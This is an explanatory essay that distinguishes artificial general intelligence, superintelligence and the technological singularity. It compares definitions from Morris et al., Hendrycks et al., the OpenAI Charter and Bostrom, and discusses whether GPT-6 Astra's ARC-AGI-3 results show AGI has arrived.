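# Superintelligence, artificial general intelligence and Kurzweil's singularity: how the three ideas differ

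## What the three terms name

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most intellectual tasks roughly as well as people can. Superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms people in virtually all domains. The technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technical change becomes so fast or so deep that it transforms human life, or that nobody can predict what comes after it. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with his own version, in which people merge with machines around 2045.

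AGI and superintelligence are terms for kinds of systems, while a singularity is something that happens to a society. Testing a machine on enough tasks could in principle show whether it is an AGI, but no test of a machine could settle whether a singularity is under way. That would take evidence about the pace of invention and how people live.

AGI and superintelligence are two different kinds of machine, and distinguishing them involves two separate measures. The difference is easy to misdescribe as one of more or less intelligence.

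### Generality and level

Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system can handle. Level is how well it performs a task compared with people. Narrow AI is a system that can handle only one task or a few, whether it performs them poorly or better than any living person.

Researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind set the two measures against each other in a grid. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, gave it two columns, narrow and general. The general column requires a wide range of non-physical tasks, among them learning new skills. The rows climb from "emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better) through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman" (better than everyone). Here is a cut-down version with a calculator, a Go program, a language model and a person on it:

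| Level | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Better than every person | Pocket calculator | Superintelligence |
| Top 1 percent of skilled adults | AlphaGo | |
| Middle of skilled adults | Smart speakers | Adult human; AGI begins about here |
| Unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | Early language model |

The calculator's place is open to dispute. The science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), calls pocket calculators superhuman but narrow, which is surely right about their arithmetic. Morris and colleagues put calculator software in a bottom row, left out above, called "No AI". That row is for things that aren't AI, however well they perform. It also includes Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service through which people do small tasks for pay, and those people perform at human level. Judged only by performance, the calculator belongs at the top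 left.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, sits in the same column. Morris and colleagues put it at the 99th percentile and keep the top narrow cell for later programs such as AlphaZero, which also plays board games. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by another team from the same company, calls AlphaGo superhuman in its one domain. The choice of row matters little here, because getting better at Go would only move the program up the left-hand column, not to the right.

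An early language model is close to the reverse case. It is trained to predict the next word in a text, which sounds as narrow as chess, yet it can converse, summarise, translate and write simple programs without specific training for each. Musser describes the first large language models as barely articulate but general. Morris and colleagues classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", the lowest level in their general column, and listed no system at any higher general level. Those entries are now three years old. Musser reports that OpenAI said AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra, released in September 2026.

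Adult humans are hard to place because the scale is defined by human performance. An average over many adults lands in the middle of the general column more or less by construction, but a single adult fits less well. Morris and colleagues take their percentiles only among people who have the skill in question, so they would compare a system's English prose with that of fluent, literate adults. Someone who has never programmed or drafted a contract would fall far short of the median programmer and the median lawyer, so by a strict count most individuals would miss "competent" on many tasks. They arguably still belong in the general column because they can learn most of these things, which is presumably why learning new skills is one of the column's requirements.

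AGI covers the general column of the grid from about the middle row upward. Writers disagree about which people and which tasks should set the lower edge, and Morris and colleagues use the label for the whole column, though they say that their "competent" level fits most earlier conceptions best. Superintelligence is the top of the same column and requires a system to be superhuman at nearly everything. Genewein and colleagues set the bar higher still, above the best that large groups of experts could do together. Machines that are superhuman at something have been common for decades, but this doesn't make them superintelligences, and Genewein and colleagues expressly rule out AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

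*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), like many introductions, lists narrow AI, AGI and artificial superintelligence as three levels of capability. This simplification obscures the difference between how general a system is and how well it performs. It ranks AlphaZero, a narrow system, below a general system that any decent club player could beat at chess. The ranking is harmless as long as the reader remembers that the step from narrow AI to AGI is an increase in generality, while the step from AGI to superintelligence is an increase in performance.

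A weakness of the grid is that it sorts systems as either "narrow" or "general", when generality also comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes graded levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures, reports that they criticised Morris and colleagues for the two-way split, and that their own five grades depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are. The objection seems correct. Gato, a DeepMind model that handles many different tasks with one network, is a fair example of a system that fits neither column. AISafety.info, a site of introductions to the risks of AI, notes that some people call such systems AGI, although most reserve the term for at least human-level general competence. Adding columns would make the boundary of the AGI region less clear, but superintelligence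 would stay at the top of the grid.

### Jagged profiles

A real system's ability varies from task to task, sometimes widely, although the discussion so far has given each system a single level. A system has a jagged profile if its ability is far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. In *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traces the expression to a 2023 study of office workers that described a "jagged technological frontier", and to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote of "jagged intelligence" in July 2024. Karpathy complained that models that could solve complex mathematical problems also gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger.

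It is possible to put a figure on this. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, take a model's score x on a task, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ (the typical spread of people's scores):

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z of 0 is the human average, and positive values are better. Each z is capped at plus or minus 3 to limit the effect of any one extreme result. On a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which gives a z of 1.99, or about the top 3 percent of an expert group. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41 percent against a human average of 64.2 percent, a z of −1.02. The standard deviation of a model's z values is its "jaggedness index", here 1.50. For the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, the index fell to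 0.91, mostly because it had become much better at the puzzles. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, so the calculation only illustrates the method, but it shows that a system can become more capable and less jagged at the same time.

The same paper notes that no person is equally good at everything either, so it counts a machine as jagged only where the machine's strengths and weaknesses differ from the typical human pattern.

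Jaggedness can lower a system's general rating on the grid because, to count as "competent", the system must reach the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, however well it does at a few. In September 2023 Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues judged the leading language models competent at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" at most things, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated the models "emerging" overall. Strengths can also hide gaps. For example, a system that looks documents up can pass for one that remembers, according to *A Definition of AGI* (2025).

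Genewein and colleagues observe that, because models already surpass people in many respects, the first machine to bring its weakest abilities up to human level will be superhuman on many tasks. "Human-level" AI is therefore unlikely to resemble a human at any stage of its development.

### Why the singularity is not on the grid

The grid describes what machines can do at a given date, while a singularity is a claim about how fast those abilities change and what the change does to people. The grid therefore has no cell for a singularity, and adding rows or columns would not create one.

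Superintelligence could exist without a singularity. If a laboratory built a machine that belonged in the top right cell and then left it switched off in a basement, society would not change. The reverse is also conceivable. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) listed several routes to a singularity, including biological improvement of the human intellect. A singularity reached that way could in theory leave the general column of the grid as empty as before.

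Descriptions of the singularity therefore use the language of growth. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, so its doubling time stays constant. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", a combined measure of the computing power behind AI, grows this way. Better chips contribute a factor of about 1.5 a year, rising investment 2.5, and more efficient algorithms 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years. However, compute is only an input to ability. If each further step in ability needs ten times the compute of the step before, exponential growth in compute produces only linear progress in ability.

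Exponential growth never reaches infinity at any date, however steep the curve looks. Hyperbolic growth does, on paper. Here the percentage growth rate itself rises as the quantity gets larger. In the simplest case the quantity at time t is

x(t) = C / (t* − t)

where C is a constant and t* is a fixed date. Each doubling takes half as long as the last: a year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and at t* the formula has no finite value. Genewein and colleagues add that in real, finite systems something normally gives way well before that, and the curve bends into an S.

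Recursive self-improvement, which means AI improving AI, might make AI progress faster than exponential because each improvement makes the next one easier or faster. An AI can help create its successor by writing better training algorithms, running experiments or producing better training data, and the successor then does the same work better. If this loop keeps accelerating, the result is an intelligence explosion. But Genewein and colleagues note that such loops often level off, as they did with AlphaZero, and that even fully automated research would still have to wait for chips, energy and experiments.

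### When the words came in

- 1958: Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalls a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann about technology approaching "some essential singularity" in history.
- 1965: I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), writes of an "ultraintelligent machine" and an "intelligence explosion".
- 1983: Vinge uses "singularity" in *Omni* magazine for the arrival of intelligences greater than our own.
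- 1993: Vinge presents his essay on "the Singularity" at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre.
- 1997: Mark Gubrud uses "artificial general intelligence" in a paper on military technologies.
- 1998: The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*
- About 2001: Shane Legg suggests "Artificial General Intelligence" as a book title to Ben Goertzel, whose book with Cassio Pennachin appears in 2007.
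- 2005: Kurzweil publishes *The Singularity Is Near*.
- 2024: Kurzweil publishes a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, so the phrase "artificial general intelligence" had two independent origins. Vinge used "superintelligence" in passing in 1993, before Bostrom defined it. "Singularity" is the oldest of the three terms by decades. Vinge's early pieces discuss minds greater than ours but have no separate name for a machine that only equals us.

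### Several singularities

"Singularity" has acquired several senses over that long history. In mathematics it is a point at which a quantity has no finite value, as at the date t* above. Von Neumann's remark, as Ulam recorded it, describes technical change so rapid that human affairs could not go on as before, and involves neither infinity nor a thinking machine. For Vinge the essential element was the creation of something smarter than people, beyond which prediction fails, and he said in a 2001 interview that von Neumann's notion "was not quite the same thing". Genewein and colleagues concede that people now use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, even if the growth is only exponential and therefore has no mathematical singularity.

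Dictionaries have not kept these ideas separate. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's definition of *Singularity* combines two changes in human life, the radical transformation of society and the transition to posthumanity, with one in machines, "the point at which artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence".

Kurzweil's sense is narrower than any of these because it includes a date and the merging of people and machines. By convention, "Singularity" with a capital S refers to Kurzweil's version, while the lowercase word refers to the general idea. In older texts, the capital does not show that Kurzweil's sense is meant, since Vinge was already using it in 1993.

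## Artificial general intelligence: breadth at about human level

On the grid of generality and level, AGI starts somewhere near the middle of the general column. The exact point depends on which people a machine has to equal, at which tasks, and what would count as evidence that it does. Few of the well-known definitions specify all three, which is a large part of why well-informed people disagreed in September 2026 about whether a new OpenAI model was an AGI.

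### From the brain to the task list

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, when he was writing about military technology. As Morris and colleagues quote him, an AGI rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and is usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. An AGI must therefore match the people who now do the thinking in a factory or an army at nearly all of their tasks, and the evidence would presumably be success on the job.

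The clause about the brain is a different sort of requirement because it concerns how the machine works. There is no agreed way to compare the complexity of a data centre with that of a brain. Morris and colleagues point out that language models do well without learning as people do, and recommend judging a machine only by what it can do. They also leave out consciousness because there is no accepted test for it.

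Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term among computer scientists, left both the brain and the army out of their definition. To them, an AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. "Cognitive" means non-physical, so the machine needs no body. "Typically" is less clear. On a strict reading, it covers only what most people can do, such as following the plot of a film, planning a holiday or picking up a card game, so a machine could qualify without being able to program or draft a lease. On a looser reading, it also covers what people typically do for a living, which is a much harder standard to meet. Legg and Goertzel named no test that would decide between the two readings.

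The computer scientist Murray Shanahan changed the verb. In his 2015 book on the singularity, an AGI is an AI that is not specialised and "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". A machine that fails at a task today can still qualify if it could pick the task up. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, make this one of the two main divisions among definitions: some ask what a system can do straight away, others what it can learn. (Their other division is by scope, from anything at all down to the important things that humans do.)

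ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation that runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A program that needs a million practice games where a person needs ten would not meet this definition, however well it eventually played.

The psychologist Gary Marcus is one of the few people to have attached a test to a definition of artificial general intelligence. His definition requires flexibility and generality, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to or better than a person's. In 2022 he proposed five tasks: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. These are a strange measure of human level, since most people could not write the program and no machine without a body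 could do the cooking. Morris and colleagues welcome a concrete test but doubt that passing these five would be enough.

### The OpenAI Charter

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI uses "AGI" to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Humans" could mean people in general or the people who do the work for a living. Only the second reading makes much sense, since an employer would compare a bookkeeping program with a bookkeeper.

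Morris and colleagues like that the definition ignores how a system works and offers money as a possible measure. But they object that some abilities most people would count as intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price. They also object that a system realises economic value only once somebody puts it to work, which laws or customs may prevent for reasons unrelated to its ability. They prefer to ask whether a system could do a job, even if nobody lets it.

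The Charter doesn't settle whether physical work counts, which matters because much paid work is physical. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include it. They base this on the company's decision to close its robotics division in 2021, not on the Charter's text.

Small changes to the wording also change the standard a system must meet. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, paraphrases the Charter as requiring a system to do all economically valuable work as well as humans or better. "All" is much stricter than the Charter's "most", but "as well as" is more lenient than its "outperform", so a machine could meet either definition without meeting the other.

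### Levels instead of a line

After reviewing nine definitions, Morris and colleagues proposed the percentile levels in the grid instead of a single threshold. They define the comparison group unusually exactly, as adults who already have the skill, but are less exact about the tasks, which are "most" cognitive tasks. These must include learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and working out what other people know or believe.

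Morris and colleagues propose that the evidence come from a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, which they describe but do not provide. It should consist of tasks people value, even if they are awkward to score, and testers should keep adding to it. They don't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, but they think it would be very high, though probably below 100 percent, since people's abilities are uneven too. Showing that a system is not an AGI at a given level is easier, because testers only need to find some tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

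Without the benchmark, whether a model qualifies depends largely on who writes the list of tasks. A model could pass on a list made up mostly of office work but fail on one that includes a lot of teaching and negotiation. The percentiles therefore make the definition look more precise than it is.

The ladder is still useful for sorting out disagreements, because many older definitions fit on one of its rungs. Morris and colleagues put Legg's and Shanahan's definitions at "competent", the 50th percentile. They also put there a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, that an AI should have to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The OpenAI Charter's definition is two rungs higher, at "exceptional", the 99th percentile. Genewein and colleagues, writing at DeepMind in 2026, use "AGI" alone to mean the "competent" rung. Two people may therefore agree about what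 the machines can do but disagree about whether AGI exists, because they are using the term for different rungs.

### A test with a score

Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, including Marcus and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, tried to supply the missing test in *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025. They define an AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built over about a century by working out which test scores rise and fall together.

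The test has ten abilities worth ten points each, and each ability breaks down into smaller ones. Testers grade a system by hand on short tasks adapted from the tests psychologists give to people. A total of 100 means AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models:

| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
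| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for storing memories are the most striking result. The sample tasks are simple, such as giving the name of a person the system met yesterday or using a document format it was taught earlier in the week. Four of the ten points for retrieval are for not making things up, which one sample question tests by asking for Napoleon's main strategy in a South African campaign he never fought. Neither model earned any of those four points.

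Software can compensate for a model's poor memory by looking up documents or by including a long record of earlier work in each request. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the second method is expensive and fails on tasks that need context built up over weeks. They regard it as using working memory in place of long-term memory.

The equal weights are open to criticism, and Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable. The choice affects how far a model appears to be from AGI but not whether it is one, because a system with full marks in everything scores 100 percent under any weighting. For the same reason, a score of 57 percent does not mean that a model is 57 percent of the way to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could score 90 percent and still be crippled by having no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along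 with the total.

A more serious worry is that AI researchers made many of the choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, separates the psychological theory, developed earlier by people with no stake in the outcome, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify a pass. It asks for those decisions to be disclosed. It still judges the approach favourably overall, mainly because "well-educated adult" is such a specific comparison.

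The bar is also higher than the phrase suggests, because a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which a degree doesn't guarantee. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a model was unlikely to score 100 within the following year. Nobody seems to have published a score for a later model.

### Where AGI shades into superintelligence

Several of these definitions require well more than human-level ability, though all are supposed to mark human level. The clearest example is the Charter, which requires a system to "outperform" professionals at most kinds of paid work, not just equal them. No person has ever come near that, since nobody is at once a good accountant, radiologist and patent lawyer. This still falls short of superintelligence, which requires a system to be *far* better at *virtually everything*, but there is only one rung between them on the ladder.

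Morris and colleagues go further by including superintelligence in their AGI scale. On their usage, "we have built AGI" could describe anything from a system a little better than an unskilled person to one that no human can match, so the statement means very little unless the speaker specifies the level.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, distinguishes three strengths of AGI. Weak AGI performs at average human level, and partial AGI at expert level on most tasks. Full AGI does roughly all human intellectual work at expert level or beyond, and Aguirre also calls it "super-human" general-purpose AI. Readers could easily mistake this "full AGI" for what a paper by Legg calls "AGI".

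Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this by separately defining superintelligence and "replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. This seems better because it lets a writer say that a machine has reached human breadth without implying that it is about to take everyone's job or outthink everyone.

### The claim that general AI arrived in 2023

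Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, two prominent AI researchers, argued in 2023 that the best language models of that year were already AGIs. As Morris and colleagues summarise it, their argument rests only on the models' generality, which was new, and allows for performance to improve later. The models could discuss almost any topic in many languages, carry out a wide range of tasks, handle images as well as text, and learn a new task from a few examples or none.

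Morris and colleagues accept that generality is crucial but reply that it must come with a minimum level of performance. If a model can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct, its generality isn't good enough yet.

The reply seems right that AGI requires some minimum level of competence, since otherwise a program that did everything badly would count. But it doesn't show how high that minimum should be, and people aren't reliably correct at mathematics either. Morris and colleagues in effect take a middle position by labelling the 2023 models "Emerging AGI". The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call machines AGI once they can attempt a broad range of tasks or only once they do them well.

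It has also lost some of its force with time. Morris and colleagues were describing the unreliability of models that struggled with school mathematics, but by late 2026 the best models were solving research problems. The mistakes models made in 2023 are no longer a good enough reason to deny that AGI has arrived.

### The claim that humans are not general

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, object to the concept itself. They argue that people call human intelligence general either because an educated adult can do many different things or because human minds can specialise in anything from plumbing to chess. They consider both reasons circular, because people define "general" by the range of human abilities and then hold up humans as the model of it.

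Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the greatest chess player ever. Any good chess program beats him, and such programs are no longer hard to write. So he is good at chess only compared with other people, who are bad at it. Evolution made people good at what kept their ancestors alive, such as seeing, walking and planning. People overlook other abilities because they lack them, so their own intelligence feels general to them.

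If that is right, definitions of AGI fail in one of several ways. A definition that covers every computable task requires something impossible, because no single learning method is best for every problem and finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave effectively nothing for each. A definition that covers only what humans do is not general, despite the name. A definition based on performance gives testers an endless list of tasks to check.

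Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment, which is the idea behind the Legg-Hutter score. They said a human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that no brain has enough, and that with the time and memory people do have, they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

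They are surely right about real brains, but it is much less clear that this undermines the definitions above. Nearly all of them use "general" to compare machines with people, which doesn't require people to be good at everything. Similarly, we can rate an engine at 100 horsepower without assuming that horses are the strongest things in nature. The argument about finite resources is also weaker if "general" covers only human tasks, because a human brain can do thousands of them on about 20 watts.

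Goldfeder and colleagues expect to be accused of quarrelling over a word. They reply that the name of a field's main goal shapes its research, and that the term "AGI" leads researchers to imitate humans when machines could be doing useful things no human can do. This is a decent reason for a laboratory to aim at something other than AGI, but anyone can still check whether a machine has the breadth of a person.

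They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills. The proposal repeats much of what they criticise, because "any task humans can do" is still defined by humans and is still an endless list, and they leave it to others to say which tasks are useful. It also requires better-than-human results throughout, which puts it much closer to superintelligence than most versions of AGI.

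### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Brockman personally believes that the company has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Reports of the company's own position differ. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, writes that OpenAI considers Astra the likely onset of AGI, and gives the Charter's definition alongside that claim, while Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, writes that OpenAI is not officially calling it AGI. Forlini reports that Brockman also told reporters AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in one big moment as he once expected.

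The most widely quoted evidence was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the latest of ARC Prize's tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test as a set of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and then plan. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, so a model can't succeed by relying on what it has read. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 135 such games and 458 human participants, and people could solve all of the games. Comparing people with machines, ARC Prize concluded at the time that "we do not yet have AGI."

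ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, which differ because of the "harness", the software that connects a model to the test:

| Setup | What carries over between requests | Best score | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Only the notes the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Adapted for OpenAI's models | The model's internal reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $18,817 |

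OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the 99.9 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared this figure with the 7.8 percent that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard setup. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent on that same setup, which is still an enormous jump. She also notes that Astra scored 96.7 percent on the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort turned off, far more than it scored at maximum effort on the standard one.

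Her title goes too far, though. The adapter contains no solutions to the games. It stops the model from losing its train of thought between moves, a problem human players don't have. The standard score is better for comparing models because the conditions are equal, but the adapted score seems fairer for judging what a complete system can do. The gap between the two scores shows how much Astra depends on outside software to retain what it has just learned.

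ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra an AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world mostly lacks. Marcus (2026) took the same view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* and expected Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks.

By ARC Prize's own definition, efficiency matters too, and there the answer depends on the unit. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. In energy it is nowhere close. ARC Prize works out that a person's brain uses about six-tenths of a cent's worth of electricity in a 90-minute session, while a full test of Astra cost thousands of dollars. (These are not like for like, as one is the price of electricity and the other the price of a service, but the gap is too large for that to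 matter much.)

A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first model to reach 100 percent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (November 2026). It did so on the adapted setup. On the standard one it scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that a team called Tufa Labs won a separate competition on the same kind of games with 72.56 percent, using an open-source system that runs offline. The conditions differed, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But a high score evidently doesn't require a system that can also draft contracts and prove theorems, which supports ARC Prize's caution.

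Applied to Astra, the definitions give different answers:

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes | The models of 2023 already did |
| Morris and colleagues, "emerging" | Yes | It beats an unskilled person at a wide range of tasks |
| Legg and Goertzel | Very likely | It can do most of what people typically do at a desk |
| Morris and colleagues, "competent" | Probably | It would depend on the list of tasks |
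| Shanahan | Unclear | It learns new games fast, but lasting skills are another matter |
| ARC Prize | Not shown | The evidence is from closed games |
| Gubrud | Not shown | "Essentially any phase" is too broad, and nobody can make the comparison with a brain |
| OpenAI Charter | Not shown | There is no test across most paid work |
| Marcus's five tasks | No | It cannot cook |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, on present evidence | It would need full marks for long-term memory |

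"Competent" is the most borderline rating. Astra is far above the median adult in mathematics, and OpenAI reports a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests work in ordinary desktop software, it scored 72.6 percent, at about 40 minutes a task. A sceptic would have to name many common mental tasks at which the median skilled adult still clearly beats it. Tasks that involve learning on the job over several weeks are good candidates, but it isn't obvious that there are enough of them to make up "most".

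The same weakness is enough to fail the Hendrycks test, which allows no gaps. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories. Astra's dependence on the adapter suggests that the problem remains, and Hendrycks and colleagues would not give credit for memory that the surrounding software provides. Astra would presumably do better than GPT-5 on reasoning. One of the points GPT-5 missed there was for working out an unstated rule from feedback, and ARC-AGI-3 requires much the same skill. A better reasoning score would raise Astra's total, but the memory gap would still keep it from counting as an AGI.

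Astra has not been shown to meet some definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's own. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks, which would be the natural evidence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises professional work that will "match industry standards", but the definition in OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to "outperform" humans. None of this shows that Astra falls short. To find out, researchers would have to decide whether to count physical work, then compare Astra with working professionals across most kinds of paid work.

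## Superintelligence: far above human level in almost everything

Outperforming professionals at most paid work, as the OpenAI Charter requires of an AGI, is not enough to make a machine a superintelligence. Writers on superintelligence mostly agree that it must be far above people, and at almost everything. They disagree about which people. Some compare the machine with people in general, some with the best person in each field, and one recent definition compares it with tens of thousands of experts working together. (I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" of 1965 is an early version of the same idea. "Super Intelligence", the US government's name for all AI, is not.)

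### Bostrom's two definitions

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His three examples of such fields were social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he gave a shorter definition, under which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller, *AI as IA*, 2025).

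| | 1998 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with whom? | "the best human brains" | "humans" |
| In which domains? | "practically every field", with three examples | "virtually all domains of interest" |
| By how much? | "much smarter" | "greatly exceeds" |

The comparison group is the most important change. The 1998 definition required a machine to beat the best physicist at physics and the best diplomat at diplomacy. The 2014 definition compares it with "humans", which could mean the best humans or people in general. A machine that greatly exceeds the average person at physics may be no better than a good undergraduate. Read literally, then, the 2014 definition is easier to meet, but Bostrom called it tentative, so it may be unfair to put much weight on one word.

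"Practically every" and "virtually all" both allow a few exceptions without specifying how many. The three examples in the 1998 version at least made it clear that a machine brilliant at science but bad with people would not qualify. The 2014 version drops the examples and adds "of interest", which sensibly excludes skills nobody cares about but leaves unclear whose interest counts.

Neither version quantifies "much" or "greatly". The later version is a little easier to test because it refers to performance, which an examiner can observe, while "smarter" in the earlier version describes the mind that produces it.

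Neither definition specifies what a superintelligence runs on or whether it is conscious. Bostrom's 1998 examples included a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured brain tissue. A superintelligence therefore need not be an AI, so some writers say "artificial superintelligence", or ASI, when they mean a machine.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The third chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms that a superintelligence could take.

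Pablo's wiki entry *Speed superintelligence* describes a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. If somebody copied a competent engineer's mind into a computer and ran it at a thousand times normal speed, it would get through nearly three years of thinking in a day, and a colleague's ten-second answer would seem to it to last almost three hours. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to the chapter, mentions that making the mind very tiny or having it live in a virtual world could partly remedy this slowness of the outside world.

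A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many very general domains. It is best at jobs that can be split into parts. For example, a hundred thousand AIs working as researchers, none of them brilliant, could divide up the whole literature on a disease in the morning and share their findings in the afternoon. The system's owner could improve it by adding members or organising them better.

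A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much smarter. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998), a mailing-list post, already distinguished "weak" superintelligence, which is only faster than a human mind, from "strong" superintelligence, which thinks better. In its example, speeding up a dog's brain produces a dog that thinks very quickly but still can't learn algebra. A quality superintelligence would be able to understand things that people can't, just as people understand things that dogs can't.

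The reading guide describes these tasks as ones that humans can't do "in practice", which seems the right qualification. In principle, a patient person with a pencil can carry out any computation that a computer can, which might suggest that the difference is only speed again. But for most interesting computations, the person would die long before the end and would not understand the steps in the meantime.

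Bostrom puts machines that are vastly superhuman in one area but useless elsewhere in a separate category, domain-specific superintelligences. Erler and Müller give the examples of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. They also discuss a proposal for an AI moral adviser that would reason about ethics better than any human expert. Such an adviser would not have to be an AGI.

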